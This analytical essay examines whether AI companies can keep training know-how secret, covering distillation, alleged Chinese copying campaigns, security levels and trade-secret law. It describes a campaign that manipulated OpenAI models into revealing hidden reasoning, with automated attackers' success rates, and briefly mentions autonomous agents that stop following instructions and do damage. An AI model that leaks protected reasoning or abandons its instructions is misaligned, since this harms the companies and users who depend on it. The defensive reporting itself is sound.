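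The exponential time hypothesis was false. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its internal Claude models found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. The exponent in the algorithm's running time becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the number of variables as that number grows. OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October, with a computer-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

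Both companies published their results, so this was not a failure of secrecy. But if either had kept the algorithm secret, its lead might have lasted only a few weeks, even though researchers had failed to solve the problem for more than 25 years. The exact time between the two discoveries is unknown because OpenAI's release date doesn't show when its system found the answer. The discoveries may have come so close together because both companies' models had recently become good enough to make them. Whenever several companies reach a similar level, one could likewise discover an AI method that another is keeping secret.

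A method for training AI should usually take longer to rediscover than this algorithm did. Everyone in the field knew the 3-SAT problem, and a proof is easy to check, as is a guess about the elliptic-curve seeds. Both discoverers also had some of the strongest models in the world. The researchers who simplified the result started from a finished proof, so their speed is better evidence of how quickly outsiders can build on a leak than of how long they would have needed without one.

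## Copying know-how through a model's outputs

A company that keeps its methods and weights secret can still expose its know-how by selling access to the model, because the model's answers reflect how it was trained. A competitor can buy access, save enough answers, and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, points out that this gets around the defences American companies have built to protect their weights.

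Trade-secret law doesn't help much either. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the law protects information only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. Copying usually breaks the seller's terms of service, which is a breach of contract rather than theft. A copier who uses false identities to regain access after the seller has cut it off may also be breaking American computer-crime law.

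### How distillation works

The developer of the new model, known as the student, first collects questions of the kind the student should learn to answer, such as programming tasks. An existing model, the teacher, answers them, and the developer throws away the bad answers. The student then trains to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Its error on an answer of n tokens is

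L = −(1/n) × Σ ln q(wᵢ)

Here q(wᵢ) is the probability the student gave to the teacher's i-th token before seeing it. If the student gives each token a probability of 10%, L is 2.3, and if it gives each 50%, L is 0.69. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower L over many answers, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

In the original version of distillation, the student model learned from the teacher model's probabilities for all possible outputs. These carry more information than text does. If the teacher gives "cold" a probability of 60% and "chilly" 30%, the student can learn that both words fit, whereas a written answer contains only one of them. Companies that sell models rarely give customers the full set of probabilities.

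According to CNAS, a teacher model can also write new practice problems, remove errors from the student's training data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Ordinary software can check a sum, but judging whether a student has correctly translated a large program into another programming language takes a very capable model.

### What the copy lacks

Distillation transfers a model's behaviour, and some reasoning ability if the answers include the reasoning steps, but not the training method. A copier with a million good answers still won't know which learning algorithm the seller used, how it chose its data or which experiments failed. The copier gets some of the benefit of this know-how, but will need a new teacher model when the student becomes outdated.

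Imitation alone can't take a student model much beyond its teacher. But a student with several teachers can learn what each does best, and further reinforcement learning can improve it on problems with checkable answers. Grading the student's answers may help more, because judging a solution is often easier than finding one, so the student might learn to write better solutions than its grader could. However, a copier who relies on reinforcement learning needs to know how to do it, which the teacher's answers don't show.

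A student may also fail to pick up behaviour that its training questions never involve. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained an American open-weight model on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that is heavily censored on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The student became better at financial reasoning but no more censored. If refusals work the same way, a student could learn dangerous skills from a teacher without learning to refuse dangerous requests. American companies give this risk as their main safety objection to unauthorised copying. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes such copying from the common practice of making smaller versions of one's own models.

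### The allegations against Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying from its Claude models, which it doesn't sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax, one of the three, redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. According to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 640,000 a day.

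Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The last column of this table applies his estimate to each company, assuming that all exchanges were equally long:

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion |
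| MiniMax | 13 million | 120–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 270–720 billion |

CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1. Three of the companies allegedly took many times that amount from Claude. DeepSeek's share would have been less than 6.4 billion tokens, though Anthropic could count only what it detected.

The US government made a broader accusation in September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and say that it made training a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper, though their summary doesn't quantify either saving. They also call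 DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the copied data.

The advisory says DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its base model, V3. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, can't have contributed to the original R1, because they came out after DeepSeek released it in January 2025. The agencies may mean the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later in 2025.

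DeepSeek had already denied an earlier version of the charge. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model would have included some AI-written text. In September 2026, the Chinese government responded to the growing pressure by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

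### How much of China's progress comes from copying

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much copying the outputs of American models has helped them. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. Analysts have neither the model nor the data, and the two training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles. This could be because programming skill is easier to copy, or because Chinese companies concentrate on skills they can sell.

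CNAS nevertheless thinks copying matters a great deal. It argues that these companies are competent and face fierce competition, so running such large campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't working. It also notes that China's industry for producing expert-written training data is less developed, which suggests that Chinese AI companies get such data elsewhere.

The argument from competence shows only that copying is worth its cost, which may be low. Buying 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $2.25 million to $6 million at $15 per million tokens, roughly what Anthropic charged for the output of its mid-range models in early 2026. Renting the chips for one of today's largest training runs would cost about $190 million. A company might therefore sensibly pay for the copied data even if it brought only a small improvement.

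Sokhansanj thinks policymakers have reacted before finding out how much distillation contributes. DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models are among the best in China. Its activity may have been closer to ordinary industry practice. Elon Musk, whose company xAI has distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, testified in court that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". American companies also copy from Chinese models. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that much of the training of Nvidia's latest Nemotron models relied on Chinese open-weight models.

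Yu and colleagues also found that a model trained on its own outputs scored as well in finance as one trained on the outputs of the stronger Chinese teacher. The training itself and the choice of examples evidently accounted for much of the gain, so not all of a student's improvement after distillation can be credited to the teacher. However, the comparison covered a single narrow subject, and a teacher should matter more for skills that the student doesn't have at all.

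The accusing companies also have a stake in the accusations. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and critics say the quality of Chinese models shows that the restrictions have failed. Anthropic replies that the models depend in significant part on copying. It may be right, but it hasn't published the account records that would let outsiders check which companies were responsible. The large campaigns probably helped Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, but the claim that copying is the core of all six companies' work goes well beyond the public evidence.

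### Hiding the reasoning

A reasoning model's working is especially useful to a copier because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out, so OpenAI shows customers only a summary. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a campaign to extract this hidden reasoning had begun in the first week of July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators manipulated the models and didn't break into its systems. OpenAI concluded that people connected with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign. The campaign may also change the legal position. Sokhansanj had written in July that the case for trade-secret theft would be different if copiers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence they could.

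On 20 November the company published OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which includes an experiment on how much the hidden reasoning is worth. The details appear in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). A teacher from OpenAI's Astra family carried out programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student, one on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other on the exact reasoning. After that, both went through some light reinforcement learning. Two tests measured how well the students could find or exploit software flaws:

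| Test | Stage of training | Student given summaries | Student given exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After imitation | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After imitation | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The table shows results when both students could think for up to about 520,000 tokens, the most the experiment allowed. The student trained on exact reasoning did better on all of them. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, it did worse on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, scoring 13.6% against 18.0% for the student trained on summaries.

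OpenAI's figures support its conclusion that protecting exact reasoning limits the transfer of ability, but they also show that a copier can achieve a lot without that reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the student that had seen only summaries was well ahead of the other student's level before reinforcement learning. A copier who knows how to do reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek and others have described publicly, can therefore make up for a good deal of missing reasoning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) go further in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, concluding that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to approximate the hidden reasoning. OpenAI tested one student model and one training procedure, and plans to try others.

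OpenAI measured how often automated attackers could extract protected reasoning. For reasoning from an earlier request, the average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% for reasoning from the current request.

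Cutting the success rate from 54% to 0.2% is a large improvement. The campaign that OpenAI disrupted made 16,000 requests over two days in July. That many attempts would yield about 8,600 pieces of reasoning at the higher rate, but only 32 at the lower one.

But real attackers may behave differently from those in the test. OpenAI used six AI models as attackers, and although these could adapt their approach, the results would not cover a method that none of them tried. An average can also hide a serious weakness. If 499 methods out of 500 always failed and one always worked, the average success rate would be 0.2%, and an attacker who found the working method would use it repeatedly until OpenAI noticed. Outsiders sometimes find flaws that a company has missed. In October, the security firm Xint reported one in OpenAI's service that had exposed hidden reasoning, according to *Stolen AI Reasoning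 Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026).

The test also can't show whether copying has become less common or less useful. Copiers can still train on ordinary answers, or switch to a competitor's model. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. The number rose sharply over the summer, which could mean more copying or better detection.

### What protection costs the seller

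Hiding a model's reasoning to prevent copying also hides it from honest customers. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), a software developer objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to find out what went wrong. When an AI agent works alone for hours, its reasoning often gives the first sign that it has stopped following instructions. If customers can read less of it, they may not notice the problem until the agent has done some damage.

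The newer safeguards also cause practical problems. OpenAI's latest models discard earlier reasoning if a developer's software edits the record of a conversation, as many programs do to save space. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and sometimes gives a worse answer. Companies now also need OpenAI's approval to resell direct access to its models.

Every filter also blocks some legitimate requests. Anthropic introduced new filters in October and said they had cut the amount of reasoning extracted through its own service by at least 90%, while wrongly stopping fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. But suppose a company receives 100 million requests a day, 100,000 of them from copiers. A filter that catches every copier but also stops 0.1% of other requests would block about 100,000 legitimate requests a day, or about half of all the requests it blocks.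 Anthropic charges for blocked requests, which it admits is a disadvantage. OpenAI's report gives no figure for requests blocked by mistake.

In a report by the public radio station WYSU (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compares the search for people copying models to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Privacy makes the search harder. Amazon sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service and promises customers that it won't share their questions or the answers with those companies, so a developer may be unable to see that someone is copying its model through Amazon. To change this, Amazon would have to weaken a promise that attracts many of its customers.

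A company could instead make its answers less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* describes one method, which slightly alters how a teacher chooses its words. One of the method's developers said in a talk that the teacher still got 80% of the problems right on a maths test, but students trained on its answers scored about 45% instead of 62%. Most of the altered reasoning looked normal, but bits of computer code turned up in problems about schoolchildren's money. The three US agencies recommend altering the answers given to suspected copiers. A wrongly suspected customer would then unknowingly pay for worse answers.

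### Secrecy against sale

Distillation weakens the case for secrecy less when the aim is to keep a lead than when it is to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. The copier can't start until the model is on sale and still doesn't know how to build the next one, so distillation does limited harm to the original company's lead. But a good copy spreads a dangerous ability even if the copier never learns how the company trained its model.

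In both cases the leak comes from selling the model, so a company can reduce it by selling less or later. Suppose copying takes three months. If a company releases a model as soon as it is finished, the copy appears three months later. Using the model only internally for the first year would delay the copy until fifteen months after the model is finished, but the company would give up a year of sales. A government project that never sold anything would not have this problem, though it would need another way to pay for its chips.

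A single company gains little by holding back while its competitors sell models that are nearly as good. Copiers learn from those models instead, and the cautious company loses customers. Keeping abilities from copiers would therefore require all the leading companies to hold back together.

Closing copiers' accounts cannot contain abilities that have already spread to open-weight models. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has copied an ability, others can freely copy it from that developer's models. When the weights are public, the next copier needs only enough chips to run the released model and train a new one on its outputs. Cheap hardware would let many more people do this, but they could copy only abilities that some open-weight model already has.

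## What it would take to keep AI know-how secret

A company that never sold access to its models would still have to protect its methods from spies, thieves and its own employees' casual conversations. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the most detailed public study of what this would involve. They describe the security a company would probably need to keep a particular method from a particular class of attacker, and leave companies to decide which methods are worth hiding.

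Much of the evidence gathered by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues comes from 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten took part remotely in their own time. The experts judged which attackers could use each method of stealing know-how and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of answers to find where their draft security levels were too weak or stricter than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts at more length and searched the literature for real cases.

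### Why valuable ideas are hard to guard

Model weights are easier to guard than ideas partly because the files are so large. Sending a terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, which leaves time to detect the transfer. By contrast, the central formula of DeepSeek's method for training reasoning models fits on one line.

Besides its size, the number of people who need an insight for their work affects how hard it is to keep secret. An insight may also exist in several forms, and a thief needs only one of them. Outsiders can infer some insights from the finished product. Anyone who used o1 could tell that it reasoned at length before answering, but a subtle change to the training may leave no visible trace.

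How much a thief would want an insight depends on how widely it applies and how long it will stay ahead of what others know. Widely applicable methods can often be described briefly because they don't rely on the details of one company's software. Many employees also need to know them because so many projects use them. The qualities that make an idea valuable can therefore make it easy to pass on, as with the transformer. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume that its best ideas are either the safest or the most exposed.

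### How know-how gets out

The study lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain know-how, grouped into nine categories. Four categories cover break-ins to computer systems: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, attacking the software that checks them, and bypassing the checks. The other five cover attacks specific to AI systems, human spying, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and indirect access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping.

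Thirty-eight of the routes come from an earlier RAND study of how to protect weights. Most of the six new ones matter because people can see, hear or remember an idea. They include coaxing information out of an employee, looking over someone's shoulder, and watching an office from outside. A spy may well be able to photograph a whiteboard through a window, which wouldn't work for a terabyte of weights.

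The experts worried most about human spies and careless talk. They also thought even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or a former employee, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

A company's own AI tools can also leak know-how, since a coding assistant that can read all the company's code may reveal one team's methods to another. Restricting the assistant to one team's files prevents this but also stops it from combining ideas across teams. That loss matters if the best AI researchers mostly work by combining known methods, as they did in the *TasteVal* experiments.

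### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 | Multi-step login, intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures for leavers |
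| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or one employee with access | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, strict travel rules |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

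Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and a company also has to protect its weights. Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, which many AI companies may already follow. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a weaker claim for level 5 than for the other levels, writing only that someone could plausibly claim it would stop most top-priority operations.

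Stopping most attacks may not be enough against a persistent state. The most capable countries can mount more than 100 operations a year of the size in the fourth row. If five of them target one company, and its defences have a 90% chance of stopping each, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is 41%.

### Why compartments matter so much

Since a company can't lock an idea in one place, its main defence is to limit how many people know it and how much each of them knows. At level 2, the company shares sensitive work only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with codewords, lists of authorised people and separate confidentiality agreements. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and even an administrator with full control of one can't read another's files. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

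The earlier leak model showed how much longer a secret lasts with fewer insiders. Dividing the knowledge gives further protection. Suppose a training recipe has five parts, each in its own compartment, and a spy agency has an independent 30% chance of penetrating each one. The agency has an 83% chance of getting at least one part but only a 0.24% chance of getting all five.

Splitting know-how among employees helps only if each part is worth little on its own. It suits know-how made up of many small improvements, but a compact idea can't usefully be split. A company can still let most engineers run the code without explaining why it works, though anyone who can read the code may work that out. Some people also have to know how the parts fit together, and an attacker will concentrate on them.

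### Research at the two highest levels

At level 4, researchers would work in soundproofed and electronically shielded rooms, with no wireless internet and no outside devices. They could use only AI coding assistants that ran on local machines, and could work from home only in an approved, fixed location. The company would check them when they left the secure area, review their publications and social media posts, restrict their foreign travel and require them to report relationships. It would also make them take holidays, because irregularities may surface when someone else does their job.

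Another measure at this level is the "canary trap", in which different people receive slightly different false details, so that a leaked detail shows who leaked it. This is riskier in research than in most offices, since a colleague might build an experiment on the false detail.

Level 5 would confine all sensitive work to isolated, heavily guarded sites. Different compartments would buy their equipment from different suppliers, in case a foreign state had tampered with one supplier's products. The rules would allow no exceptions, even in an emergency that had stopped work. Nobody could belong to two compartments, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a particularly difficult rule because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Some of the measures at levels 4 and 5 may need government help. Secure buildings and vetting programmes can take years to set up,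 so a company that waits until it has a secret worth this much protection will probably be too late.

Secrecy on this scale would slow the holder's own research, though nobody has measured by how much. The experts largely agreed that the highest levels of secrecy would be burdensome and that strong attackers made them necessary. They disagreed about whether the know-how was valuable enough to justify the burden.

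### How far to trust twenty experts

The group knew more about security than about AI research. Eight of the 20 experts worked in security engineering or leadership and three specialized in human spying, but only one listed AI research as an area of expertise and only one listed AI safety. The group was therefore better qualified to judge what spies can do than how badly compartmentalizing information would disrupt a laboratory. The experts' backgrounds also seem to have influenced their answers. Those from intelligence mostly thought shielded rooms and soundproofing were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

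The number of experts is also small. Each expert gave yes-or-no ratings, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined into a five-point scale. If 14 of 20 experts called an attack feasible, the share among all comparable experts could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, even if the 20 were a random sample, which they weren't. Nobody has tested the five levels against real attackers. The table is best read as an informed first guess at what each level requires.

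A more important limit for containment is that the study covers only theft and leakage. It leaves companies to judge how likely outsiders are to discover an insight independently. A company that reached level 5 could still lose its secret if a competitor made the same discovery.

### Aschenbrenner's case for state protection

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for accepting such drawbacks in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that thousands of people at AI companies had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks or compartmentalization of information. He predicted that China would obtain key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

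Aschenbrenner thought methods needed strong protection years before weights did. He argued that stealing the weights of GPT-4 would not help China much in the long run, but that companies were already inventing the methods that far more powerful models would use. He expected these methods to help as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips raised the cost of computing for Chinese companies perhaps threefold.

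Aschenbrenner believed that companies could keep AI know-how secret, because only a few dozen people at a company needed the details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms manage to protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour. The comparison with trading firms is only partly convincing, since nobody can buy a trading strategy and study how it behaves, as competitors can with an AI model. Aschenbrenner thought that keeping secrets from a determined state would also require the government's power to vet staff and imprison leakers, and data centres guarded like military bases.

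He answered the objection that this would slow American research by arguing that it is better to keep 90% of the speed of progress as a national advantage than to keep none because everything gets stolen. He also argued that a gradual start would be less painful than a sudden crackdown later. He accepted that a company might lose to its competitors if it alone slowed down by 10%, so he wanted all companies to accept the same burden.

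Rivals can rediscover a secret method on their own, which the comparison between 90% and nothing ignores. A company that works at 90% of its former speed for two years loses 2.4 months of progress. Security is worth that loss only if it delays rivals by more than 2.4 months beyond the delay they would face anyway. That is plausible for a method that leaves no trace in the product, but less so for one like o1's, which several competitors matched within months of its announcement.

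Aschenbrenner's forecast is hard to judge. Chinese developers obtained the main breakthrough of the following year, but public evidence doesn't show that spies helped them. They could work from published algorithms, and some may have copied American models' outputs. Aschenbrenner also expected a few American companies to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. By late 2026, the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, were only months behind. Either leaks or rediscovery could explain this.

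Companies have since tightened their security, though by less than he wanted. OpenAI reportedly told staff working on o1 to check that colleagues were on the project before discussing it in shared offices, and it later introduced fingerprint checks and kept some technology on offline computers. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections for the weights of its most capable models, but did not claim they would stop the strongest states. No leading company is known to have moved its research to a site like those at level 5.

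The US government has not taken over the protection of AI research either, and has mostly acted after a loss. In February 2026 it imposed sanctions on a Russian broker in its first use of a 2022 law on stolen trade secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). That July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were looking into whether Chinese AI models had misused American technology, according to IIPLA's *U.S. Treasury Secretary Signals Possible Sanctions on Chinese AI Firms* (2026).

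### What trade-secret law can do

American law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to register it, and protection can last indefinitely, whereas a patent expires. But the law forbids only improper ways of getting the information, such as theft, bribery or breaking a promise of confidentiality, so independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful.

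Protection also ends once the information becomes generally known or "readily ascertainable", meaning others could easily discover it lawfully. After DeepSeek published its method for training R1, for example, no company could claim that method as a trade secret, even one that had discovered it first.

Copying a model's outputs is harder to classify under trade secret law. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes a case in which a program collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. An appeals court held in 2020 that taking such a collection could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. It is an open question whether the same reasoning applies to distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs.

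The prosecution of Linwei Ding is the main criminal case about AI secrets. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files in 2022, while a Chinese technology start-up was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, as the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced.

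In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft convictions, each of which carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one year less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

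Aschenbrenner considered Google perhaps the most secure of the AI companies, yet Ding took thousands of pages from it. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called his methods "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A well-organised spy would presumably have done better. Ding was sentenced four years after the thefts began, when much of the information must have been out of date. The sentence might deter an engineer with a career and family in the United States, but it would do little to deter someone safely abroad.

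Civil cases show that the law can do little about knowledge in people's heads. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of obtaining secrets through former xAI employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good in June 2026. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of these employees, an engineer, to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's staff knew he might have done so. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she distinguished asking a new employee about past work from encouraging theft.

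Even an employer with a stronger case may be unable to stop former staff from competing. In February 2026 a judge agreed with the software company Palantir that three former employees had probably broken their agreements when they founded the AI start-up Percepta, but he let them keep working there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Gets Partial Win in Fight With Ex-Workers at AI Startup* (2026).

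Proving that a rival used a stolen method is also difficult. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that the owner has to describe the secret precisely and then show that it went into a model whose workings even its developers may not understand. Courts have not ruled out such claims entirely. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* reports that a lawyer at the firm thinks the suit Apple filed against OpenAI in July 2026 is stronger than xAI's. Overall, though, trade-secret law protects files much better than it protects what employees have learned from experience.

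### What secrecy hides from everyone else

Measures that keep out spies also keep out people with legitimate reasons for access, such as independent researchers who want to check how a company trained a dangerous model. Companies also have an interest in defining their secrets broadly. xAI, for instance, tried to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. A court refused to suspend the law, according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*.

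A company can reduce this problem by publishing the results of safety tests without the training methods, and by showing the methods to a few reviewers who promise confidentiality. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include protection for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards. These measures would cover many of the dangers that worry outsiders, but review becomes harder at level 5. If nobody may enter more than one of the most sensitive compartments, no single reviewer can see how the whole system works, and exempting reviewers from this rule would make them obvious targets for spies.

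Rival governments may also want to see inside each other's AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers a world in which countries hold back each other's projects by threatening to sabotage them. This needs security strong enough to keep dangerous systems from terrorists, but weak enough for governments to see how far their rivals have got. Security near level 3 might achieve both. At level 5, a government that could no longer see its rivals' progress might assume the worst and attack early. However, it's doubtful that anyone could deliberately set security at the right level, especially as spying methods improve.

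Secrecy can also concentrate power. If only a few people know how to build the most capable AI, they gain an advantage over everyone else, including the legislators who are supposed to oversee them. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting bad regime, such as a global dictatorship, as high if the United States runs a secret national project. They suggest spreading control among several parties so that no single party could use the systems alone. But more people would then have the knowledge, which would make it harder to keep secret.

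### Restricting the research itself

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people until researchers know how to make it safe. Their paper lists about 400 research questions, including some on how to protect "algorithmic secrets". They ask which secrets most need protection and suggest ranking them by how much compute they save. AI companies are best placed to rank them because they know the secrets, but Barnett and Scher think outsiders may have better incentives to do it honestly.

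Other questions concern legal precedents, such as invention secrecy orders and the "born secret" rule, and what can limit the spread of a method that is already public. Barnett and Scher also ask whether cutting researchers off from compute might push them to find better methods faster, which would gradually weaken the hardware controls. None of these questions has a settled answer, although the RAND study partly describes the protective measures and their costs.

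MIRI's main proposal goes well beyond secrecy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would cap the number of operations in a training run, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Safe existing AI applications would remain available.

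The ban on research is there because a cap on compute becomes less effective over time. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that better algorithms and hardware make it easier to train a dangerous model. If the cap is 10²⁴ operations and methods improve threefold a year, a permitted run in five years would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations now, roughly the scale of today's largest training runs. Even if methods improved only 1.6-fold a year, it would achieve what now takes about 10²⁵. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than ten months.

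Hiding new methods instead of banning the research would slow this process only for outsiders. It would not address MIRI's main worry, that the developers themselves will lose control of what they build. Secrecy also fails if someone else finds the method, while a research ban, if it works, reduces the number of people looking. The proposal therefore shares Joy's aim of not producing the dangerous knowledge, although it allows exceptions and covers a much narrower field.

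But a ban is harder to define than a cap. The same experiment might make models cheaper to run in hospitals and easier to train for forbidden purposes. The proposal lists permitted research to protect harmless work, but officials would have to keep updating the list, and scientists would probably avoid anything near the boundary. Inspectors would also have to know the forbidden methods, so a ban would still depend on some people keeping them secret.

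The most obvious objection is that an agreement can't bind researchers in countries that refuse to join. They could publish new methods, as DeepSeek did. MIRI replies that the coalition doesn't need every country to join, because controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing would let it deter and detect projects elsewhere. This is a reasonable answer today, since very few places can make such chips. It would fail if enough hardware were already privately owned, because foreign researchers could publish the missing method and people everywhere could use it.

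Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) write in the version published this July that MIRI's plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also acknowledge that the political will to adopt it doesn't yet exist.

Barnett and Scher see some reasons progress outside the coalition might become harder. The easy ideas may run out, or new ones may be too difficult for people to find without very capable AI. Years of private research could also widen the gap between what insiders and the public know. This last possibility is a reason to keep secrets alongside the other controls, because a rogue group would start further behind.

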